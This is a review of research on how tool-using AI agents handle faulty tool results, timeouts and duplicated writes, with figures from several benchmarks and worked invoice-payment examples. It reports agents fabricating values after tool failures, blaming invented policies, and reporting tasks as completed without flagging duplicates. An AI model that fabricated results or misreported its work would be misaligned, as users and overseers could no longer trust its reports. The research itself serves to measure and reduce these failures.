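A channel that is easier to defend isn't necessarily less dangerous. McMahan and colleagues also attacked an agent that had 20 steps to cross a 10 × 10 grid with patches of lava. The attacker could act only in two corner regions. Without an attack, the agent's best policy scored 3.

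| What the attacker altered | Score of the undefended agent |
|---|---|
| Observations | −100 |
| True state | 0 |
| Actions | −160 |

Altered actions did the most damage, even though they belong to the tractable case. A defensive policy that passed between the two regions still scored 3 under the strongest attack.

These hardness results don't directly rank the channels for agents that use tools. The tractable case requires the agent to see the full state, and the invoice agent doesn't see it even when nothing is wrong. The agent already has to solve a POMDP, so the theorem doesn't show that defending it against dropped or altered calls is easy.

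### Memory works in both directions

McMahan and colleagues point out that the best defence generally depends on the history of observations. Recurrent policies carry information from one step to the next. Schott and colleagues cite work in which such policies limited the harm from a single false observation because each decision drew on a whole sequence of observations.

But the false observation also stays in that sequence. After reading "Balance: 500 euros", the invoice agent may refuse the payment, ask the supplier to wait and then postpone the next invoice as well. To reproduce this with action faults, an injector would have to replace all three actions in a coordinated way, since dropping a single call would not have the same effect. For an agent with memory, the equivalent action fault must therefore depend on what the agent read earlier.

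### One valve, three faults

The following example is invented, and its arithmetic comes from no published source. A gauge shows whether an agent must set a valve to the left or to the right. The agent reads the gauge once and sends one command. Consider three separate versions of the task, each with one possible fault that occurs with probability 0.1:

- The gauge shows the wrong side.
- The command reaches the valve reversed.
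- The valve slips to the other side after the agent has set it.

In each version, the valve ends up on the correct side with probability 0.9. Someone who knew only the correct side and the final position could not tell the three versions apart, however many runs they recorded.

Now give the agent one of two remedies. The first is to read the gauge three times and follow the majority. If the errors are independent, at least two readings are correct with probability

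0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

The second is to look at the valve after setting it and, if it isn't where the agent meant it to be, set it once more. If the agent sees the valve's position correctly and the second attempt fails as often as the first, the probability of success is

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99

| Fault | No remedy | Majority of three readings | Check the valve and reset once |
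|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong gauge reading | 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.9 |
| Reversed command | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Slip after setting | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

Taking extra readings doesn't help if the gauge was right, and checking the valve doesn't help if the gauge was wrong, because the agent finds the valve where it meant to put it. The remedies also depend on the fault being transient. If the gauge is stuck, all three readings are the same and the probability stays at 0.9.

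The second remedy works equally well against a reversed command and a slip, so this agent does not need to distinguish the action fault from the dynamics fault. It would need to if the remedies differed, for example if a mechanic had to rewire the controls for one fault and tighten the valve for the other.

The formal equivalence holds for a fixed set of readings and actions. With one reading and one command, the three versions are the same decision problem. If the agent can take a second look at the gauge or the valve, each version becomes a new problem with a different solution. An engineer can simulate whichever fault is easiest to build to predict how often an agent without such checks will succeed, but choosing which check to add requires knowing whether the error arises before or after the agent decides.

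## What do agents do when what they read is wrong?

Agents notice most error messages but miss many wrong values. When a wrong value looks normal, they often use it in the next call or the final answer, sometimes even after checking it. Even when they realise a source has failed, they often don't switch to another one.

A bad reading can be a corrupted value, a truncated result, or an error message in place of the data. An error may also mean that the query never reached the service, which would be an action fault. The distinction hardly matters for a call that only reads, because the call changes nothing and the agent lacks the same information either way. Typos and paraphrases in a user's request also disturb what an agent reads, but *AgentNoiseBench*, a benchmark of noisy conditions, separates user noise from tool noise.

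If the invoice agent reads a balance of 500 euros instead of 5,000, it first has to suspect that the figure is wrong. It can then query again or check the figure against other records. If the figure stays wrong, the agent needs another source, and if it finds none, it should tell the company that it couldn't establish the balance.

### Noticing the problem

Kraishan measured whether agents noticed a fault separately from whether they recovered from it. The study tested six models, a reasoning model and an ordinary "instruct" model from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The agents worked on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated services, including a file system, a travel booking site and a trading platform. The analysis covers 1,694 of the 1,920 runs, because the planned fault never occurred in the rest. A separate language model read one tool result and the agent's next words, and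 judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It did not know whether there had been a fault.

| What happened | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| No fault, call succeeded | 26.8% |

The three loud faults each call for a different response: retrying, working without the tool, or rewriting the call. Yet agents noticed all three at nearly the same rate, 91.3 percent overall. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error signal rather than to the content of a result.

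The last row of the table shows that agents also objected to correct results, so some of the objections behind the 58.8 percent in the row above may have been right by chance. If agents object to 26.8 percent of results regardless of whether they are correct, they recognised only about 44 percent of the wrong values.

Wrong values barely changed the final state of the simulated services. Runs with a wrong value ended in the same state as a clean run by the same model 60.4 percent of the time, while two clean runs matched each other 63.3 percent of the time. This comparison does not cover what the agent told the user, which may have included a wrong figure.

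### Trusting the tool over one's own answer

An agent can suspect that a value is wrong and still use it. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools whose results they had altered. In web search results, they replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one. In summaries written by a second language model, they replaced one of the main claims. In the output of a tool that runs code, they rescaled every number and sometimes reversed the number's sign.

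One measure was how often the wrong content appeared in the agent's final answer. Using a search result is often reasonable, since an agent searches for things it doesn't know. A second count therefore included only questions that the model had answered correctly without a tool.

| Tool | Wrong content in the answer, all questions | Wrong content in the answer, questions the model could answer alone |
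|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column is the better measure of over-trust. All 14 models knew without searching that the first animal to orbit the Earth was Laika, yet several answered "Albert II" after reading the altered search results. GPT-5.4 nano solved 93.6 percent of the arithmetic problems on its own, but accepted the wrong output on 60.2 percent of those it could solve.

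Agents were less likely to accept implausible errors. When the false search result was the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, agents used it in 12.6 percent of cases. They also accepted wrong arithmetic much more often when the code tool returned it than when the user supplied the same output, which suggests that they trust a calculation more because it came from a tool.

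Stronger models also have this problem. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted about half of the plausible wrong answers on a subset of the search questions.

Yang and colleagues also found signs that agents doubted wrong results. Agents often made more calls when results were wrong, and in some reasoning traces they questioned a result and even stated the correct answer. They still gave the user the wrong answer, rarely with a warning.

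### Silent ingestion

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) studied the same problem with real files and databases and a local web server. Its testbed, RetryRealistic, has 30 tasks and nine types of fault. The study tested Llama 3.1 in two sizes, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with 2,100 planned-fault runs in total, and sorted the final answers into three groups. Correct answers could come from any valid route, fabricated answers asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and honest failures reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

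| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| All nine types | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

The label "fabricated" also covers answers in which the agent invented nothing. In one run, a truncated read returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them correctly but reported the sum, $32,000, as the total revenue. The true total was $48,750.

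The 38.3 percent may understate the risk of partial data, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, it changed nothing, for example because the original result had only one row.

Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content itself affected whether agents fabricated answers. They kept the task, the tool and the point of failure fixed and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2 percent of runs with partial data and 16.0 percent with an explicit denial. The difference was small for the smaller Llama model (37 versus 33 percent) and large for DeepSeek-V4 (25 versus 0 percent).

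Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for the mechanism in which an agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it, without retrying or flagging it, and bases its answer on that data. In 554 of 609 runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once. Of those 554, 27.8 percent ended in fabrication.

This supports their account but doesn't prove that the agents never doubted the data. Both faults were persistent, so repeating the call would have returned the same bad result. An agent could have checked with another tool instead.

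Many failed retries don't seem to drive agents to fabricate. Across persistent faults, agents fabricated in 20.7 percent of runs with at most one retry of a visibly failing call, and in 7.0 percent of runs with three or more. But partial data never causes a visible failure, so all runs with that fault are in the group with few retries. The comparison therefore doesn't show that retrying makes agents less likely to fabricate.

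Kaynar and colleagues stress that the type of fault matters more than the model. But fault type explains only 6.1 percent of the variation in fabrication, compared with 3.8 percent for the model, so neither predicts the outcome of a single run well.

### Does reasoning help?

Kaynar and colleagues repeated their tests without chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The share of correct answers stayed the same, but fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent overall and from 38 to 52 percent under partial data. Kraishan's results seem to conflict with this. Reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than instruct models from the same family. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often and recovered about equally often.

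The two comparisons differ because Kraishan prompted all six models to work step by step. Even the instruct models could therefore reason in writing, whereas Kaynar's agents without chain of thought issued their actions directly.

The studies also measured different things. Kraishan's judge looked for a reaction in what the agent wrote after the tool result, so an agent that saw a problem but didn't mention it counted as not noticing. Kaynar and colleagues graded the final answer, so a model could do well by rejecting a bad value in its reasoning and finding a better one, without ever mentioning the problem. The 9.3-point difference covers all four of Kraishan's faults, three of them loud, so it doesn't measure how much worse reasoning models are at spotting a wrong value.

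Yang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They tested two sizes of Qwen, each with and without thinking, and the thinking version adopted fewer plausible wrong values with all three tools. For the larger model in web search, the rate fell from 75.7 to 57.7 percent. Yet Kraishan found the largest deficit in noticing in Qwen, at 16.6 points, and Qwen was the only family with solid evidence of a deficit. Reasoning may make a model less likely to use a wrong value and also less likely to report it. To test this, researchers would need to compare the private reasoning, visible comments and final answer from the same runs.

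### Checking again

Repeating a query is usually safe, unlike repeating a payment whose confirmation was lost. Whether the repeated query helps depends on what it returns.

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) gave agents data-analysis tasks in which the source tables stayed correct but a program altered what the tools returned. In one example, the agent asks which store had the highest revenue and gets the right amount, $450,000, with the wrong store. Checking whether the amount is plausible doesn't reveal the error, so the agent has to go back to the original rows.

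In tests with a GPT model on 118 such tasks, altered results lowered the success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the software framework around the model. If the program altered only one result, restarting the task helped even when the agent wasn't told to check anything, because the second attempt could read clean data. If the program could also alter later results, some agents checked again and still adopted the wrong answer. Tao and Yin therefore record separately whether an agent checked and which answer it finally gave. Human reviewers of 200 runs confirmed that some agents had checked and still answered incorrectly.

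*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' recovery from transient faults and from persistent ones ("permanent" in the paper). Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four fault types: loud transient, loud persistent, silent transient and silent persistent. Silent faults return well-formed results with errors such as physically impossible values or contradictory dates.

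The recovery rate is the share of affected runs in which the agent responds appropriately. An appropriate response can be to retry after a transient fault, work around a permanent one, or stop if there is no workaround. The table gives averages over nine models, all prompted with a warning that tools might fail. The figures for silent faults are derived from the differences that Zhu and colleagues report.

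| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent | 27.7% | 17.6% |

On average, recovery was 37.15 points lower under silent faults than under loud ones. The drop is smaller for permanent faults, largely because agents recover from so few of the loud ones. The table covers failed actions as well as false readings, because ToolMaze returns the false response instead of running the tool. If the tool was supposed to book a flight, the agent gets a confirmation for a booking that never happened.

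Recovery also improves slowly with model size. Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in parameters went with a gain of 17.85 points in success without faults, but only 4.88 points in recovery. Zhu and colleagues suggest that recovery may need separate training. The trend rests on six models from four developers, though, so other differences between the models may contribute to it.

### Changing source

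If a source stays wrong, the agent has to stop relying on it. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, which the agent has to find through a search function. Each task takes at least five tool calls. The benchmark replaces some of the tools that lead to the answer with tools that return an error, return a wrong value without signaling an error, or perform a similar but different function. The wrong values can be as odd as a refund status of "tuna". At least one working route to the answer always remains.

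Silent wrong values lowered accuracy more than errors or misleading substitutes did in every model tested, with the same tools replaced each time. When all three kinds of fault were mixed, agents that called a silently failing tool used its value as input for another call in 42.2 percent of cases, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 75.5 percent. Agents never used an error message as input, though they sometimes kept searching for tools that needed the missing result.

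GPT-5.4 solved 51.90 percent of the tasks when nothing was blocked, around 30 percent when only one route remained, and 11.36 percent when that route was the longest one. Both the loss of shorter routes and the faults contributed to these drops.

In failed runs with blocked tools, 71.1 percent of the unproductive calls came after the agent had already seen at least one tool that would have brought it closer to the answer. When agents stopped with a wrong answer, Liu and colleagues told them to keep exploring, but this raised accuracy by less than five points for most models.

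Sometimes an agent can repair the source. In RetryRealistic, the agents normally could not change the permissions of a file they couldn't read. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers after a denied permission rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent, while the smaller Llama model reached only 4.2 percent. The rate of honest failure under denied permissions was therefore high partly because the agents weren't allowed to make this repair. In a real company, the denial may be deliberate, so an agent should not simply override it.

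### Reporting that the data is unavailable

Models differ in how they end a run that has gone wrong. In PlanBench-XL's blocked tasks, GPT-5.4 usually said it couldn't determine the answer, while Llama 3.3 70B gave a wrong value in 71.7 percent of its failed runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without reaching an answer in 85.1 percent of its failed runs. GPT-5.4 gave up while a working route still existed, but the user at least knew that the answer was missing.

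*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) examines what agents claim after a tool fails. If the program that runs software tests crashes, for example, an agent has no grounds to report that the tests pass.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi and Kenzhebayev, 2026) tested 1,024 items in which the tool always returned something unusable. With a prompt like those used in deployed agents, 14.10 percent of responses were dishonest. In those responses, the model either asserted a value that the result could not support or declined to answer and blamed an invented policy or limitation. The rate fell to 0.87 percent when one sentence was added to the prompt requiring the model to state "OK" or "FAILED" for the retrieval before answering.

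### Instructions and monitors

Telling agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value helps with failures they can recognise. When Kaynar and colleagues gave their agents this instruction, fabrication after a denied permission fell from 15 to 6 percent, but under partial data it went from 38 to 40 percent. An agent that treats incomplete rows as the full set has no reason to report missing data.

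Telling agents to check results has had mixed success. Kraishan instructed one pair of models to check after every call whether the result was as expected. The models detected 60.6 percent of wrong values without this instruction and 59.6 percent with it.

ToolMaze's longer prompt included a warning that tools may fail, instructions to check for missing fields and unreasonable values, and permission to stop if no route worked. With this prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate under silent transient faults rose from 6.75 to 43.25 percent, but MiniMax M2.7's did not improve. Yang and colleagues also found that instructions to verify results reduced the use of wrong content with all three tools.

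One possible reason for the difference is that many of ToolMaze's errors are visible in the result itself. A negative stock count is suspicious on its own, but a price that is 30 percent too high may not be. ToolMaze's prompt also gave more specific advice and a clear way out, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these helped.

Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor, a stronger model that watches the agent after an error appears and can suggest a correction. Before the agent submits its answer, code checks whether the values in it appear in any tool output and recalculates simple totals. If the answer fails this check, the agent can revise it once. The monitor raised the overall share of correct answers from 45.6 to 56.3 percent and cut fabrication from 17.3 to 10.8 percent.

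The monitor helped less with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. In 224 of 324 such runs, it never acted because no error had appeared to trigger it. The final check could not catch the mistake either, because a sum of incomplete rows still matches the rows the agent received. A monitor would need outside information to catch it, such as how many rows the table should contain.

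### Changing records without the required information

A failed lookup is more serious when the agent changes something afterwards. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* introduces APIFault, a test that makes lookups fail when an agent needs them to justify a change. It uses airline customer-service tasks from the Tau2 benchmark without changing the tools, the simulated user or the scoring. An audit checks whether each change the agent makes to the airline's records after the first failed lookup is supported by a successful tool result or by information that the rules allow the agent to take from the user.

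Agents that tried to work around the fault could still complete the task, but some of their changes were not supported by the information they had. The ordinary success score can hide this. Suppose an agent can't retrieve the rules for a ticket, guesses that the passenger is allowed to cancel it, and cancels it. If the guess is right, the records end up in the expected state and the agent passes.

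Requiring agents to stop, hand the case to a person or verify the information again reduced unsupported changes. But agents then finish less work on their own, and people or backup procedures have to deal with the rest.

The same applies to the invoice agent, which is allowed to pay only if the account covers the amount. If the balance query fails and the agent pays anyway, the payment may still go through because the account holds enough money, but the agent had no way to confirm that when it paid.

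## What happens when a call is dropped, altered or sent twice?

After a timeout, the strongest models usually check whether a call took effect before they send it again. This check prevents nearly all duplicates when the call has either failed or finished, but it fails when the call is still on its way. An agent also gets no warning when the network delivers a call twice. In both cases, the service has to recognise the repeated request. If something alters an argument, the service correctly executes a request the agent never made, and agents seldom correct the error.

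### A lost request and a lost response

When the call to pay invoice 4417 times out, the agent can't tell whether the network lost the request or the bank paid and the network lost the response. The agent should resend the request in the first case and do nothing in the second.

Li's LIMBO sandbox deliberately produces such identical timeouts. Li distinguishes five hidden outcomes of a write, a call that changes something. The write may be absent, committed, late, partial or duplicated. After a timeout, the first three are observation-equivalent, so an agent cannot tell them apart from the response or an early query. A read-back, a query made after the action to check whether it took effect, helps only once the effect is visible.

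The agents in LIMBO could not tell from the timeout alone whether the service had executed the call. Li compared pairs of runs that differed only in this respect. The agent's first action after the timeout was the same in 87 percent of these pairs, compared with 82 percent for pairs of independent runs of an identical case.

### Retrying, stopping or reading back

The best action depends on how likely each outcome is and how much harm each mistake would do. The figures below are invented for illustration, and the arithmetic does not come from a published source.

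Out of 10,000 payment calls, the network loses 200 requests, or 2 percent. The bank executes the other 9,800, and the network loses the responses to 294 of them, or 3 percent. The agent sees 494 timeouts, and the probability that the bank has paid is

294 / (200 + 294) ≈ 0.595

Let a duplicate payment cost 100 and a missing payment cost 40.

| What the agent does after the timeout | Expected cost |
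|---|---|
| Retries at once | 0.595 × 100 ≈ 59.5 |
| Stops | 0.405 × 40 ≈ 16.2 |
| Reads back and retries only if the payment is missing | the cost of the read-back |

The last row assumes that the read-back is always accurate and that the retry works. Under these assumptions, reading back is the best choice whenever it costs less than 16.2.

Without a read-back, retrying is better than stopping only if the probability that the bank has paid is below 40 / (100 + 40), or about 0.286. But if a missing payment cost 200 because the supplier would cut off a delivery, retrying would be the better choice here, since stopping would cost about 81 on average and retrying would still cost 59.5.

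The calculation changes if some requests are slow rather than lost. Suppose the network loses 200 of the 10,000 requests as before, but another 100 are still on their way when the agent reads back. The agent then finds no payment in 300 cases, and in a third of them the original payment will still arrive. Retrying now has an expected cost of 0.333 × 100 ≈ 33.3, compared with 0.667 × 40 ≈ 26.7 for stopping, so the agent should no longer pay again just because the read-back shows no payment.

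### How often agents duplicate a write

Li used LIMBO to find out whether preventing duplicates depends on the model, the harness or the tool's contract. The contract is what a service guarantees about a call, such as whether it detects repeated requests and how soon a query shows the call's effect.

The twelve task templates cover ordinary office and operations work, such as billing several customers and notifying the finance department, or deploying software to a test system and then to the live one. There are twelve kinds of fault, and each fault is attached to a particular write so that every model is tested on the same fault in the same situation. The agent can use the services' own tools, wait, ask a human operator for help, and file a final report listing any uncertain operations. An effect ledger, which the agent can't see, records what actually happened. A duplicate counts even if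 the agent later reverses it, because the customer had still paid twice until the reversal.

The study covers 25,930 episodes with nine models, three commercial or open-source harnesses and a minimal harness built for the experiment. The table shows results from the minimal harness for six of the strongest models and two weaker ones. The ninth model, GPT-4.1, completed only part of the programme, so Li left it out of the pooled figures.

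| What happened to the write | What the agent saw | Six strongest models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed, response lost | timeout | 0.5% duplicated | 18% |
| Executed, then a misleading server error | HTTP 500 | 8% | 47% |
| Still on its way, executed after 90 seconds | timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| Delivered and executed twice | success | 74% | 75% |

The strongest models almost always read back after a timeout to check whether the write went through, which explains the first row. When the service had not executed the write, agents still completed the task in 99 percent of episodes and created a duplicate in 0.6 percent, so they weren't simply reluctant to act.

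The same habit of checking before retrying fails when the first request is delayed. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a post on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It checked the list of posts, found nothing and published again. The original post appeared 90 seconds after the first attempt. The agent reported the task as completed.

Double delivery affected all eight models in the table almost equally, in 74 or 75 percent of cases. No error appears, so a better model has nothing to react to. The other cases were safe mainly because of how the services handled the calls.

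Li then used a Shapley decomposition to estimate how much each factor contributed to the differences in duplicates. This method divides the variation that a statistical model explains among the model's factors.

| Factor | Faults that an immediate read-back can resolve | Faults that it can't resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 8% |
| Contract | 30% | 81% |
| Kind of fault | 18% | 10% |

The resolvable faults are lost responses, misleading errors and batches that stopped halfway. The other group is late requests and double deliveries. These percentages are shares of the explained variation, not of all variation. Li added the split into two groups after registering the analysis plan. In the planned analysis, which pooled all faults, the contract accounted for 36 percent and the model for only 9 percent. Pooling hid the model's importance for lost responses.

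The choice of harness made little difference in a separate experiment, where GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes, Codex CLI and the minimal harness duplicated writes in 26 to 30 percent of faulty episodes.

The instructions mattered more. Each task ended with a sentence asking the agent to perform every action exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates rose from 12 to 22 percent for resolvable faults and from 58 to 71 percent for late requests. Companies seldom write such a sentence into every task, so the rates in the first table are probably lower than those in everyday use.

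### Why checking isn't enough

Li proves that the failure with late requests does not come from a lack of skill. The proof concerns a write that has a new effect each time the service executes it, and a service that can't recognise repeats. The call times out at time t₀. In one case, the service never executes the original request, and in the other, it executes the request at t₀ + δ. A query shows an effect only after a lag λ.

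The first proposition concerns any agent whose actions depend only on what it observes. If it always completes the task within time T in the world where the request is absent, it always creates a duplicate in the late world when δ is greater than T + λ. The proof has four steps:

1. In the world where the request is absent, the agent can complete the task only by sending it again. It therefore does so by t₀ + T.
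2. In the late world, the original request has no visible effect before t₀ + δ + λ. Until then, every query returns the same result in both worlds.
3. The agent has therefore observed the same things in both worlds when it decides to resend, so it resends in the late world too.
4. The original request then takes effect as well, and the write has happened twice.

Suppose the invoice agent always pays again within ten minutes if it finds no payment, and the bank's records lag by two minutes. Any original payment that arrives more than twelve minutes after the timeout will then be a duplicate. A more careful agent can only wait longer before paying again, which delays payment when the original request really was lost.

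The second proposition shows how an idempotency key can solve this problem. The key is a label sent with a request so that the service carries it out at most once. Suppose the service supports such keys, returns the original outcome for a repeated key, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent can then resend the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement, and the write happens exactly once in all five hidden outcomes.

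The proof that the request takes effect exactly once has two steps. Every copy of the request carries the same key, including copies still in transit or duplicated by the network, so at most one copy takes effect. The agent keeps sending the request until the service acknowledges it, so at least one copy takes effect.

With a key, the agent no longer has to find out which fault occurred, because resending is right in every case.

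### Waiting

Without a key, the agent can still avoid duplicates if it knows the longest time a request can be in transit. It waits until both this time and the read lag have passed before reading back. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

In LIMBO, all 123 agents that chose on their own to wait at least a minute before resending a late write created a duplicate. Nearly all were using a service whose queries lag, and they waited for the documented lag after the error. They should also have allowed for the time the original request might still need to arrive.

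Li therefore tested software that waits a set time after the original request, then reads back the state before allowing a retry. The table shows how often the agent achieved every effect exactly once and the average episode length in simulated minutes.

| Policy | Every request 90 seconds late | Requests between 40 seconds and 2 hours late |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39%, 2.9 min | 34%, 2.8 min |
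| Wait 1 minute | 43%, 3.2 min | 42%, 2.9 min |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99%, 6.2 min | 67%, 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | 84%, 49.9 min |
| Every write accepts a key | 91%, 0.9 min | 92%, 0.9 min |

If the delay is always 90 seconds, waiting two minutes is enough to reach 99 percent, which is better than agents achieved with keys. But if the delay varies widely, even an hour is too short for 18 percent of the requests. Li chose that distribution of delays, so the exact rates are weak evidence about a real bank, but any service without a firm limit on delays would still have the problem.

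### Reusing a key

In LIMBO's normal setup, only the billing service and one social platform accept keys. When Li changed the services to accept a key on every write that could cause a duplicate, agents attached keys in 98 percent of faulty episodes. Duplicates fell from 61 to 9 percent for late requests and from 74 to 7 percent for double deliveries, averaged over four models.

The remaining duplicates show that an agent must attach a key to its first attempt and reuse it unchanged when it retries. In 432 cases an agent sent a late request again with its original key, and none of these produced a duplicate. In 56 cases the agent had left the key off the first attempt, and 68 percent of these ended in a duplicate. Twice an agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both times the write happened twice.

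Software, rather than the model, can create the key, but it then needs a rule for which calls count as the same action. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) derives the key from the task, the tool and the arguments. Two identical calls within a task therefore get the same key, which is right for a retry but wrong if the company owes a supplier two equal payments. Including an invoice number in the arguments would solve this.

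A key is also useless if the service ignores it. UndoBench tests automatic recovery in twelve workflows and counts only cases where the agent completed the same task in a clean run. With Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, software that simply repeated a failed call up to three times recovered in 78.4 percent of cases when the connection had failed before the service acted. It recovered in only 21.5 percent when the service had executed the call but the acknowledgement was lost.

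Attaching keys raised the recovery rate after a lost acknowledgement to just 33.2 percent, because only three of the twelve workflows used a service that recognised them. When Sah and colleagues made every service recognise keys, recovery reached 97.2 percent and duplicates disappeared. In 17 of the 21 remaining failures, the model returned an empty or invalid response before it called any tool, so the lost acknowledgement did not cause them.

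Keys can also expire. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models services that recognise a key only for a stated period. A retry that is safe at noon may create a duplicate the next day, so an agent that waits a long time for evidence can lose the chance to resend safely.

Some writes need no key because they include a condition. If the instruction were to pay invoice 4417 only if it is still open, the bank would reject whichever payment arrived second, provided it checks the status and pays in a single step.

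### Preventing duplicates without knowing what happened

Even when a service suppresses duplicates, the agent may not know whether its action took place. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested this by interrupting a program that carries out an agent's tool calls. The full version records each action before sending it, attaches a stable key that the target service honours and, after a crash, asks the service what happened. Xu removed some of these parts in turn and compared the results with those of three simpler versions that had neither keys nor a way to recover.

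Besides duplicates, Xu counted orphaned effects and ambiguous outcomes. An orphaned effect exists at the service but has no final entry in the program's own log. An outcome is ambiguous when the program can't determine whether the action took place.

| Version of the program | Duplicates | Orphaned effects | Ambiguous outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Doesn't ask the service after a crash | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
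| Keeps no log of its actions | 0 of 300 | 170 of 170 | 0 of 100 |
| Each simpler version | 117 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 34 of 100 |

The totals differ because each problem can arise only under certain faults. In the second row, keys prevented every duplicate, but after every crash the program had an action it could neither confirm nor rule out. A later experiment with lost and delayed responses gave the same result. When the program did not ask the service, there were no duplicates, but every observed outcome remained ambiguous.

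This matters for the invoice agent even though a second payment call with the same key would be harmless. If the program restarts and never resends the call, someone still has to find out whether the supplier was paid.

On Linux, the full version completed 42 actions per second, while the simplest version completed 319. The full version also marked an action as finished only if it could save evidence of the action, so when Xu made saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

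The perfect scores call for some caution because Xu's preprint has not been peer reviewed. Its 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems all reuse 96 model responses to 24 cases. The models did not respond to the faults, so the study measures the software around the agent. Xu's own test service also honoured every key, which many real services would not.

### Software that checks before it retries

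A harness can read back on the agent's behalf. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built a wrapper that sits between the agent and its tools. After an unclear response, it works as follows:

1. It waits briefly and queries the service to see whether the intended result exists.
2. If the result exists, it reports success and doesn't repeat the call.
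3. If the result is missing, it sends the call again with the same key.
4. If the query is inconclusive, it waits and checks again until it runs out of attempts.

The check has to cover the whole result. A partial write may create an invoice row without the amount, so checking only that the row exists would miss the error.

Mansoor and colleagues ran a small Gemini model 300 times on two tasks, activating a customer account and recording an invoice. At the highest fault level, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72 to 20 percent for the customer task and from 76 to 20 percent for the invoice task.

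They also tried a version that checks but never retries. It did at least as well as the full wrapper, with about 20 percent duplicates against 28 percent, and about 80 percent of tasks completed against 72 percent. This suggests that most of the benefit came from the check, but the test covered only one task at a medium fault level, so it doesn't show that retries are useless.

The comparison favours the wrapper, because the unprotected agent was prompted to retry without checking and to leave out keys. A strong model with a normal prompt behaves differently. A similar wrapper in Li's LIMBO left Claude Opus 5.5's rate of exactly-once success at 77 percent and raised the rate of the weakest of the four models tested from 59 to 62 percent.

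Automatic retries without a check can make a good agent worse. Many software libraries repeat a failed request before the model sees the error. When Li added such retries to the harness, exactly-once success fell from 72 to 50 percent, because the harness sent the payment again before the model could check whether the first payment had gone through.

### Asking for help and reporting uncertainty

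When no key exists and a read-back can't show whether the write took effect, the agent has to escalate the decision to a person with better information. In LIMBO, that person is an operator who can see what happened to every write that returned an error and who answers after 15 simulated minutes.

One platform in LIMBO offers no way to list its posts. When a write there went wrong, the strongest models escalated in 87 percent of episodes, and 13 percent ended in a duplicate. When a write had no key but the models could look it up, they usually checked for themselves, and 28 to 31 percent of episodes ended in a duplicate. Being able to check made agents less safe, because they trusted a query that couldn't show requests still in transit.

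A protective layer can have the same effect. Li built a guard that attaches keys where possible and reads back before a retry, and the model is informed that it will do so. With the guard, GPT-6 Sol escalated late requests in 3 percent of episodes instead of 12 percent, and its duplicate rate for these faults rose from 50 to 71 percent. The model asked for help less often when told to expect a check, but that check could not detect the problem.

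An agent can also help by listing the write as uncertain in its final report, but agents rarely did this. The main experiment had 1,279 episodes that produced a duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90 percent of them, and in 80 percent it did so without listing any uncertain operation. A person reading one of those reports would have had no reason to look for a second payment.

The agent has to choose between reading back, reusing a key, waiting and escalating, and the choices affect each other. Waiting for the bank may use up the time needed to notify the supplier, and the operator may not answer before the invoice is due. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a planning problem. Their program keeps a list of all hidden states that fit the evidence so far and allows an action only if it would be safe in every one, even the unlikely ones. So if a payment could still be on its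 way, an empty read-back doesn't justify a retry without a key.

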